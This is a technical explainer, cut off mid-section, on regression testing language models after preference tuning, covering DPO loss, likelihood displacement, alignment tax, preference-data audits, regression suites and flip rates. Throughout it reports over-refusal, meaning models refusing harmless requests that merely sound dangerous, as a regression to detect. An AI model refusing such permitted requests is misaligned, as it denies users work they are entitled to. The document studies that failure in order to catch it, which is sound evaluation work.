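# Regression testing after preference tuning: broadened refusals, shortened reasoning and lost capabilities

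## What preference tuning changes and what counts as a regression

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. It starts after the model has learned from a large body of text (pretraining) and usually from worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjust the model's weights so that it favours the better kind. The baseline is the set of weights saved at the start of this stage, and a tuned checkpoint is any set saved during or after it. Regression testing, a practice from software engineering, means running both on the same prompts to find anything the baseline did acceptably that the tuned checkpoint does worse.

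The preference pairs cover a small part of what people will ask, but each training step alters weights that the model uses for every answer, so tuning usually causes some regression.

### From a pair of answers to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In a simple example from *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is "Explain how solar panels work." The chosen answer starts with cells that absorb sunlight during the day, while the rejected answer describes cells that discharge "mystical energy absorbed from moonbeams". The label records only which answer is better, not why.

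Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss, which one can write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta\,\bigl(d(y_w) - d(y_l)\bigr), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or fragments of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the baseline. The difference $d(y)$, called the log ratio, is the logarithm of the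 answer's current probability minus the logarithm of its baseline probability. It measures how much the answer's probability has changed since tuning began, and is positive if the answer has become more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if unchanged.

The preference margin $m$ measures how much tuning has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the baseline. The margin can be positive even when the rejected answer is still more likely. For example, if the rejected answer was a hundred times as likely as the chosen one under the baseline, and tuning cuts that to ten times, the margin is positive, but the model is still ten times as likely to produce the worse answer.

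The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the margin $m$ into a number between 0 and 1. At the first step the policy and the baseline are identical, so $m = 0$, $\sigma(m) = 0.5$ and the loss is about 0.693. Widening the margin always lowers the loss further, though it never reaches zero. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, so pairs with a low or negative margin get the most weight.

That leaves $\beta$. Higher values give the policy more incentive to stay near the reference, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) puts it, and the arithmetic shows why. To reach a margin of 2, the two log ratios must differ by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only by 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. With the larger $\beta$ the push fades after a smaller change in the model. (Margins from runs with different $\beta$ are therefore not on the same scale.)

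Reinforcement learning on a reward model is the older method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank answers, trained a reward model to predict the rankings as a numerical score, and then tuned the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty, again scaled by $\beta$, for drifting away from the baseline. The language model trains on answers it generates during training, unlike in DPO, where it trains on the fixed text in the pairs.

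### Why prompts outside the pairs change

The same weights produce every answer, so training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2025) study this influence step by step in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that, after training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the change in the probability of $y$ on another prompt $x'$ is approximately proportional to $K(x', x)$, a similarity computed from the gradients of the two prompts. Two prompts are similar in this sense if a change of weights that alters the answer to one also alters the answer to the other. "How to kill a python process" may be similar to real threats by this measure, even though a person would not confuse them.

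In one experiment, three models were fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful passed 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary request, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% during the early and middle part of training. These were supervised runs, so the percentages do not carry over to preference tuning, but there too the same weights handle both harmful and harmless prompts.

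Preference tuning can also change a model's behavior on prompts unlike those in the tuning data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, applied DPO with 60,000 general-purpose pairs to a one-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse harmful requests during SFT. Its refusal rate on such requests fell by 32 points, averaged over three benchmarks and three runs. Reinforcement learning on only greatest-common-divisor problems also reduced refusals. A sister model, trained on safety-related text at the very end of pretraining, scored within about a point of the first before tuning but lost 24 points under the same DPO. Regressions are therefore hard to predict from baseline scores, because two models with similar scores can lose quite different amounts.

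Shared weights would matter under any kind of training, but DPO adds another difficulty because its loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. In an invented example, the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?", $\beta$ is 0.1, and checkpoints A and B are two possible results of tuning.

| | Baseline | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "No, 91 is 7 times 13." | 30% | 60% | 15% |
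| Rejected: "No." | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| All other answers together | 50% | 36% | 84% |
| Preference margin | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Loss on this pair | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

In A the chosen answer has doubled in probability and the rejected one has fallen to a fifth. In B the chosen answer has halved and the rejected one has fallen to a twentieth. Either way the ratio between the two has improved tenfold, so the margin and the loss come out exactly the same. But B now gives 84% of its probability to text that appears in neither answer. Some of that might be "No, it is divisible by 7", which would be fine. It might also be "Yes". The loss contains no term for it. (Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have minute probabilities, but the ratios work the same way.)

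Training can end up at B even though the gradient pushes the chosen answer up, because it also pushes the rejected answer down, and that push spreads to anything the network represents similarly, often including the chosen answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the two updates as entangled, so that probabilities can move in undesirable ways while accuracy on the pairs improves. Ren and Sutherland found a related "squeezing effect": if DPO runs for too long on answers that the model did not write itself, even the desired answers become less likely, and probability shifts to whatever output the model already gave the highest probability.

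Preference tuning can widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers almost entirely by making the rejected ones less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026), this accounted for more than 96% of the growth in margin, while the chosen answers stayed about as likely as before. The loss in that study included an extra term to keep the chosen answers likely, so the result gives little indication of how far their probability would have fallen without it.

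### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the pattern in checkpoint B "likelihood displacement". It occurs when the average log probability of the chosen answers falls even though training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the text that gains probability is about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if that text is substantially worse, for example opposite in meaning.

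To rule out complicated causes, one experiment used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to favour "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its worst, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Llama-3-8B, trained to favour "Yes" over "No", had an even larger drop, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains were in variants such as lower-case "yes". A tester can therefore learn very little about harm from the drop in the preferred answer's probability, and has to look at what the model now writes.

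In their main experiment, they tried to make two moderately safe models safer. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, they sampled two answers from the model being trained and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both answers or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one. They then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

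| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the held-out prompts showed similar drops. So training a model to refuse, with no competing goal of helpfulness, made it refuse much less. The make-up of the pairs probably caused this. The models already refused most of the prompts, so for over 70% of them both the chosen and the rejected answer were refusals, and lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs of two non-refusals, which had the same effect on refusals. With a different set of answers, written by a range of models and labelled by people, the chosen answers gained probability and the refusal rate did not collapse. That comparison makes the explanation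 fairly convincing, at least for these two small models.

The same paper notes that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still treat displacement as a critical issue and propose a separate training method for pairs whose answers are too alike.

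Most DPO runs log the margin and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both answers in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves the right way, so accuracy on pairs does not establish that generated answers have improved. Xiao and colleagues also cite earlier findings that larger margins need not mean better performance. Detecting a regression therefore requires evaluating generated answers, and that requires deciding what would count as a worse one.

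### What counts as a regression

A regression is something the baseline did acceptably and the tuned checkpoint does worse. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use much the same definition for preference tuning and call each case a negative flip, a term from image classification. Regressions can be common even in a model that has improved overall. In one of their runs, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, gave the tuned model a win rate of 56.0% but rated 24.1% of its answers below the baseline's.

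The word "acceptably" matters in the definition because some new refusals are intended. Suppose the baseline explains how to break into a neighbour's email account and the tuned checkpoint refuses. A score that counts completed requests would record a loss, but the baseline's answer was never acceptable, and the developers wanted the tuned model to refuse. Labelling a new refusal as good or bad therefore requires first deciding how the model should treat that prompt.

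Changes of style are harder to classify because whether they count as regressions depends on who or what reads the answer. A tuned model may drop its greeting, use more headings or write "1" where it used to write "Item 1", and none of this makes an answer worse for a human reader. Yuan saw the change from "Item 1" to "1" when tuning a model to extract fields from company filings. Partway through tuning, accuracy was 61.6% under strict string matching and 98.8% once the scorer accepted both forms. But if a downstream program accepts only "Item 1", the new form breaks it, and the change is a regression.

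Alignment tax is a narrower notion: capability lost as a side effect of training for preferred or safe behaviour. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on a general evaluation suite before alignment minus the score after,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}).$$

In that paper, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model, but to judge a single round of preference tuning, one would use the baseline instead. Ouyang and colleagues gave an early example of the tax in 2022, when their reinforcement learning lowered GPT-3's results on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Because the tax is a difference between two totals, gains can hide losses. If tuning breaks five answers and repairs five others, the tax is zero despite five regressions.

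Three kinds of regression can sit behind a healthy margin, and each needs its own tests.

Over-refusal means refusing all or part of a request that should be answered. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the baseline answers "What are the toughest questions in the world?" with a list, while the tuned model avoids a direct answer.

Shortened reasoning affects models that write thinking tokens to work through a problem before the final answer. In an invented example, the baseline and the tuned checkpoint are asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The baseline adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, subtracts the six multiples of 15 that it counted twice, and answers 47. The tuned checkpoint stops after the addition and answers 53. Its addition is correct and its final answer is brisk and well phrased, so a reader who does not check the count may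 well prefer it.

A model can also lose off-target capabilities, which are abilities that no preference pair exercises. Yuan's pairs contained analytical prose and tool calls, and the model became far worse at sorting queries under five fixed labels, a task that none of the pairs covered.

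## Reading the preference data and building the regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of prompts, grouped by category, that a tester runs on both checkpoints. It can only reveal the loss of an ability that someone thought to include, so the tester should start building it before any training, by reading the preference pairs to see which behaviours training will favour and which the pairs don't cover.

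In an invented example, a team plans to tune a reasoning assistant on 12,000 preference pairs, of which 8,000 are chat, 3,000 are safety pairs and 1,000 are short coding tasks. In every safety pair, the chosen answer is a refusal after brief thinking. The data contains no mathematics, languages other than English, long documents or tool calls (requests that the model sends to another program, such as a search engine).

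### Counting refusals and lengths

At least a quarter of the chosen answers in the invented data are refusals. To measure this share in real data, the team needs a definition of refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as a refusal if it declines all or part of the request, and sorts refusals into 16 categories. Some are "should not" refusals, made on grounds such as safety, and others are "cannot" refusals, where the model lacks the information or the means. Counting the two kinds separately helps because they point to different regressions. For example, a model that has learned from many "cannot" answers might claim it cannot read a file when it can. The classifiers trained for the paper can do the counting, but they do not judge whether a refusal was right, so someone still has to read a sample from each topic.

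Searching the preference data for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss many problems. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (*Beyond the Safety Bundle*, 2024) read 4,200 chosen answers from the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the raters had picked them because the alternative was worse. Training on such pairs can teach a model to give incompetent answers on sensitive topics.

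For each topic, the audit should also record how many chosen answers refuse and how many answer in full. If they all refuse, the pairs contain no example of a harmless request on that topic. Some prompts in the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF were not dangerous (one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup). The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appeared more often there than in the "helpful" part, so a model could learn to treat the words themselves as signs of danger. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on HH-RLHF with DPO and report over-caution that differed between demographic groups.

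The tester should check length next. Raters often reward thoroughness, which figured in 39% of the data in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), while concision figured in only 15%. For a reasoning model, the tester should count thinking tokens and final-answer tokens separately, because the total can hide a large difference. Suppose the chosen answer has 50 thinking tokens and 250 final-answer tokens, while the rejected one has 250 and 50. Both total 300, but the pair favours less thinking. The audit should also note if the pairs contain no thinking at all.

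These counts need to be kept by category because an average over all 12,000 pairs in the invented data could look normal when two thirds of them are chat. If the rejected answers in the safety pairs contain long thinking and then comply, every safety pair favours short thinking over long, and nothing in the pairs limits that preference to harmful requests.

### Tasks, languages and context lengths

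In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each pair in five public DPO datasets. One dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only code. The table gives some of the task shares for the other four.

| | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | 273,000 | over 60,000 | 44,000 | 11,000 |
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
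| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding and debugging | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Role playing | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |

An audit should give the number of pairs in each category as well as its share, because shares alone can mislead. Role playing makes up 5.1% of HelpSteer and 1.5% of TuluDPO, but TuluDPO has more role-playing pairs, about 4,100 compared with about 540.

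Four of the five datasets were 96–99% English. The fifth, TuluDPO, had about 12% in other languages, mostly French and German, so it would be of little help to a team whose users write in Japanese. Long inputs are even rarer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) discarded conversations longer than 2,048 tokens from the seven preference datasets they studied in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and lost less than 1% of the data. The audit should also list output formats, such as prose, tables, tool calls and the fixed labels that Yuan's model became worse at using.

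Training on one kind of task can make some models worse at others. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on Code-Preference-Pairs. The one based on Llama-3.1-8B improved from 57.9% to 70.7% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but fell from 55.0% to 45.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The one based on Qwen-2.5-7B also improved at coding and stayed at about 59% on ARC-Challenge. A kind of task missing from the preference data is therefore worth testing, even though the model may not get worse at it.

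### What separates chosen from rejected answers

The two answers in a pair usually differ in several ways at once. To find out which differences matter, Movva and colleagues look for those that recur across a whole dataset:

1. They convert each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) and subtract one embedding from the other.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each difference as a few features. They allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
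3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model then tests the description on 300 other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with the difference in word count held fixed.

On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse, so a team that merges the two datasets is training on contradictory labels about refusals.

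Many of the LMArena refusals were correct, but voters preferred an unsafe answer. When Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of 1,000 such pairs, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed. They tested only a reward model, so the size of the effect on an assistant's answers is still unknown.

A feature list also helps in choosing what to put in the suite. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse, so a model tuned on it might stop expressing uncertainty where it is warranted. Its suite should include questions with no known answer and requests too vague to act on without a clarifying question.

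The method finds only correlations, and its features captured only about two thirds of the predictive signal that a trained reward model found (about 30% on HH-RLHF). Movva and colleagues also kept only English prompts and removed those with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. For the 1,000 coding pairs in the invented example, the team would do better to run both programs against tests. Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in Code-Preference-Pairs where the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one just had more comments. Such a pair teaches a model to write comments, regardless of its task label.

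*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an alternative without an autoencoder, in which a language model turns preference pairs into written principles. When Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, 28 of its top 50 principles predicted the labels, against 43 of their 50 features. Inverse Constitutional AI also did not identify the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

### Finding faulty labels

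Djuhera and colleagues scored both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, ORPO and HelpSteer, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining 20–30% are not necessarily mislabeled.

Some pairs are near-ties (UltraFeedback sometimes gives both answers the same score). The reward model also makes mistakes, and it was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it was not a fully independent check. Still, some of the disagreements probably reflect bad labels. Djuhera and colleagues filtered a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, to keep only the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label. Training on those pairs alone raised average benchmark scores by 0.7 points in one model and 0.4 in another.

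Automatic checks can also miss most of the faults. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned documents and compared automatic detection with a full human review. The automatic methods found only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels. But the full review took seven annotators about two years, which is too long for a round of tuning.

Reading a small random sample from every part of the data takes less work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports reading twenty cases from each of three parts of a dataset of tribunal decisions. One part was clean, another had about 20% wrong labels, and in the third, 5 of the 20 summaries contained invented facts. The same sampling odds apply to any data, including chat pairs. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of twenty will contain at least one wrong label about 99% of the time, but if only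 2% are wrong, it will contain none about two times in three.

To repair preference labels, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flipped a label only if three different language models all marked it wrong. This rule avoids many bad corrections, but it leaves a wrong label in place if even one of the models marks it correct.

### The coverage map

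After the audit, the team can sort the tasks the assistant should be able to do into three groups. A task is covered if the pairs include prompts for it and the chosen answers show the desired behaviour. It is close to covered if its prompts resemble those in the pairs in topic, wording or form but need a different response. It is absent if no pair exercises it.

The number of prompts is not enough to decide this. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure a preference only where the two answers differ. If both answers in every coding pair pass the tests, the pairs cover coding style but not correctness, so correctness belongs in the second group. Separating close from absent also takes judgement. Here is a map for the invented example.

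| Group | Category | Where the test items come from |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Everyday chat | Pairs set aside before training, user prompts |
| Covered | Harmful requests | Pairs set aside before training, public benchmarks |
| Covered | Short coding tasks | Public benchmarks with runnable tests |
| Close | Harmless requests that sound harmful | Contrast prompts, past failures |
| Close | Requests that are only partly harmful | Contrast prompts |
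| Close | Chat questions that need several steps of reasoning | Newly written questions with known answers |
| Close | Debugging and longer programs | User prompts, past failures |
| Absent | Mathematics | Public benchmarks, newly written problems |
| Absent | Other languages | Prompts by native speakers |
| Absent | Long documents | Questions whose answers sit at known places in the text |
| Absent | Tool calls | Recorded tasks, replayed with a dummy tool |

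The safety pairs are most likely to do damage in the second group. These pairs teach the model to think briefly and refuse, but on the nearby prompts it should think longer or answer. A few items should also combine categories, such as a harmless but alarming question in Spanish, because the model might handle each part well separately and fail on both together.

How many items each category needs depends on how small a loss the team wants to detect.

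### Filling the categories

Public benchmarks are easy to obtain and come with answers, but their prompts tend to be tidier than what users write. Real user prompts, collected with permission and stripped of personal details, include misspellings, missing context and mixed requests. They don't come with answers, so someone has to decide what an acceptable one would be, preferably before seeing either checkpoint's response.

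Past failures are complaints and bugs from earlier versions. They are worth keeping because a problem that one round of tuning caused may return in the next, though they are little help in finding new kinds of failure.

Contrast prompts come in sets that differ by a few words. "How do I open my shed without the key?" needs an answer, and "How do I open my neighbour's shed without the key while he's away?" probably needs a refusal. If the tuned checkpoint refuses both, it has learned to react to the subject rather than the request. Following the findings on HH-RLHF, the team can also write versions of one harmless question that differ only in the religion or nationality mentioned. For reasoning, the team might pair a simple calculation with the same calculation plus an exception in the last sentence, which a model that stops reasoning early would miss.

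Sampling several baseline answers per item before choosing which items to keep reduces the number of false regressions. Only items that the baseline got right can regress, but a single correct answer may be luck. If the baseline gets an item right half the time, even an unchanged model would fail it half the time on the next run, and a suite full of such items would show regressions where there are none.

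The team then has to check the test prompts against the preference pairs. If a prompt appears in both, the tuned checkpoint has been trained on it and the baseline has not, so the overlap can hide a regression. Overlap with the pretraining data distorts the comparison less, because both checkpoints have seen it. Overlap with the pairs is easy to miss when the prompts come from public sources. TuluDPO includes conversations from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT use that would otherwise be an obvious source of real prompts. UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks Djuhera and colleagues used. Their Llama-based model gained 3.4 points on TruthfulQA after training on UltraFeedback, and overlap might account for some of that. But it gained 9.3 points after training on code pairs, so overlap is not the only cause of gains.

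The easiest step is to check for identical prompts, which is how Djuhera and colleagues removed duplicates when they merged their datasets. This check misses any prompt with even one changed word. A more thorough check also searches both prompts and answers for long runs of shared words, then uses embeddings to find the training prompts closest to each test item for a person to read. The embedding search can catch paraphrases and, with a multilingual model, translations. When there is a match, the team should drop either the test item or the training pair.

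### Why there must be two suites

During tuning, a team repeatedly checks test results as it compares checkpoints, changes $\beta$ and adds pairs to fix failures. Each of these choices fits the model a little more closely to the items in the suite, even if none of those items enters the training data.

Picking the best of many checkpoints is enough to cause this. Suppose twenty checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of getting any item right on a 100-item suite. Their scores will typically vary by about 4 points by chance, and the best will score around 87%. On new items, that checkpoint would score 80% on average, like the rest. Real checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller, but selection still inflates the score of the checkpoint the team wants to keep.

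The team should therefore divide its items into a development suite, which it can consult as often as it likes, and a held-out suite, which it opens only for the final decision. Both suites need to cover every category on the map. Related items have to stay in the same suite. If one version of the shed question is in the development suite and the other is held out, a fix for the first will also improve the second. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research practicum, recommends splitting preference data by prompt or conversation identifier for the same reason. Translations, paraphrases and questions about the same document can also share an identifier. Past failures that the team knows well belong in the development suite, and newly written variants of the same problem belong in the held-out suite.

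The held-out suite is safest with someone outside the tuning work. Before opening it, the team should settle and record the checkpoint, scoring rules and generation settings. If the team then uses the checkpoint's failures to choose new training pairs, the items it studied become development items, and the next decision needs new held-out items.

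## Comparing the old and new checkpoints answer by answer

The tester runs the baseline and the tuned checkpoint on every item in the suite, scores the answers, and compares the two scores for each item. This shows where the tuned checkpoint scored lower, and someone can then read those answers to find out what went wrong.

The comparison is fair only if the weights are the only difference between the runs. The baseline's scores may be weeks old and come from other machines or an earlier version of the software. Rerunning the baseline takes computing time, but it is usually easier than working out afterwards what else changed.

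### Matching the two runs

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one string, in which a chat template marks where each turn begins and ends. Without the markers it was trained on, a model may ramble, fail to stop, or carry on writing the user's question. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran benchmarks without a template and note that the scores are a lower bound on what the models could achieve with one. If only the tuned checkpoint lacks its template, its lower score will look like lost ability. The template usually sits in a file beside the weights, and tuning code can overwrite it, so the tester should log the exact string each checkpoint receives and compare a few of these strings between checkpoints.

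The logged strings also include the system prompt, which holds standing instructions. An instruction such as "be concise" could shorten an unchanged model's reasoning, and "decline anything unsafe" could make it refuse more. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the tester supplies none, so the prompts may differ even if the tester leaves the field blank in both runs.

Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks each token. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and top_p limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) varied both settings for nine reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing the temperature alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and changing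 top_p by up to 8.

The recommendation to give each model its own best settings makes sense for ranking unrelated models, but in a regression test it could hide a loss. If the tuned checkpoint keeps its score only at a new temperature, users who stay at the old temperature get worse answers. Both checkpoints should therefore run at users' current settings. If the team plans to change the settings at release, it can also run the tuned checkpoint at the new ones.

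Using the same random seed for both checkpoints does little to match their answers, which soon diverge because the checkpoints assign different probabilities to the next token. Repeated runs of one model also differ. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds, with the largest on contests of only 30 or 40 problems.

The token limit caps the length of an answer. The published evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues list for one mathematics contest used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. If the baseline ran at the high limit and the tuned checkpoint at the low one, many of the tuned checkpoint's longer solutions would be cut off before the final answer and marked wrong. Most of these cut-off solutions would be on hard problems, so the result would look like a loss of reasoning.

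Numerical precision is easier to overlook. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits but round it differently. Du and colleagues ran the same weights in both formats with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so it should give the same text every time. The text differed on 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. For 19% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, switching formats changed whether one three-billion-parameter model got the final answer right.

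The differences start where two tokens are almost equally probable. Rounding then decides which one the model writes, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. In a test of 100 GSM8K prompts on a smaller model, 59 produced different text, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied at the step the researchers measured. The new text is often just as good. On a coding benchmark, the three-billion-parameter model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of the problems, but the programs had the same test outcome for 97.6%.

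Hardware and batch size (how many prompts the machine handles at once) can also change a checkpoint's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results from greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In the 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9%, and changing the configuration could alter the length of a response by up to 9,000 tokens. An evaluator could easily mistake such a difference between two checkpoints for shortened reasoning. A 32-bit format removed nearly all the variation in accuracy, but it needs more memory and may not be the format users get. Using the same machines, batch size and format for both checkpoints is more practical.

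Before comparing checkpoints, the tester can run the baseline in both set-ups and compare the answers. Tuning cannot have caused any flips between them. If there are clearly more flips than between two runs on a single set-up, some setting still differs.

### The flip table and the negative flip rate

In the invented example, the team runs 500 mathematics items on both checkpoints and cross-tabulates the scores.

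| | Tuned checkpoint right | Tuned checkpoint wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| Baseline wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Accuracy has fallen from 84% to 80%, a net loss of 20 items. But the tuned checkpoint lost 40 items and gained 20 others, and only the table shows this. (Whether chance could explain such a result is a statistical question.)

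The 40 items are the negative flips. Researchers report them as a negative flip rate, but they use two denominators:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{40}{500} = 8.0\%, \qquad \text{NFR}_{\text{right}} = \frac{40}{420} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The first rate is the share of all items that went from right to wrong. The second counts only items that the baseline got right, so it estimates the chance that something that used to work no longer does. Dividing the first by the baseline's accuracy gives the second (8.0% / 0.84 ≈ 9.5%), so readers can convert between studies that report that accuracy. A flip rate reported without its denominator is ambiguous, and the two possible readings differ more when the baseline is less accurate.

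Negative flips minus positive flips equals the net loss, so a fall in accuracy gives a minimum for the number of negative flips but not a maximum.

### Flip rates when models are updated

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language-model updates, calculating it as a share of all items. They trained BERT, an early language model, on classification tasks such as spotting paraphrases, then replaced it with other models. In recognising duplicate questions, replacing it with a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the items flipped from right to wrong.

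Even retraining the same BERT with a different random seed flipped an average of 4.31% of items across seven tasks, although average accuracy fell by only about half a point. On the smallest task, with about 300 items, the rate was 11.43%. When Xie and colleagues took a majority vote of five retrained models, the average flip rate fell to 1.90%, so much of the flipping was probably random variation between training runs. Preference tuning also varies randomly between runs. A second run on the same preference pairs might lose a partly different set of items, so a single flip is weak evidence about what the model learned from the pairs.

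In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured flips in larger models, including some that generate text. They replaced the underlying model, for example Llama 1 with Llama 2, and retrained a small task-specific add-on each time. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of items flipped from right to wrong. Another 10.44% must therefore have flipped from wrong to right, so about a fifth of the items changed in total.

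Their GSM8K result shows how much the denominator matters. The same update flipped 8.49% of all items, which looks milder than HellaSwag's 10.27%. But Llama 1 had solved only 24.45% of the problems, so Llama 2 lost about 35% of what its predecessor could solve, compared with about 14% on HellaSwag. (Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, which are likelier when a model is this weak.)

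Echterhoff and colleagues also count items where both models are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to work around the old mistakes. Counting these items is also useful after preference tuning. If the baseline gave a wrong number and the tuned checkpoint refuses to answer, the item is among the 60 that both got wrong, so the flip rate doesn't include the new refusal. The tester should read some of those 60 items too.

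Summaries have no single right answer, so Echterhoff and colleagues scored them by how many words they shared with a reference summary and counted any decrease as a flip. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, 49% of summaries got a lower score, although the average rose slightly. Two equally good models would also come out near 50%, because almost any rewording moves the score up or down a little. A continuous score therefore needs a minimum loss before a change counts as a flip, or at least a report of how large the losses are. Echterhoff and colleagues do report the size of the losses.

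### FlipGuard and flips that a judge decides

Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to preference tuning itself. Their method, FlipGuard, looks for likely flips during training and adds a term to the loss to prevent them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{flip}}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

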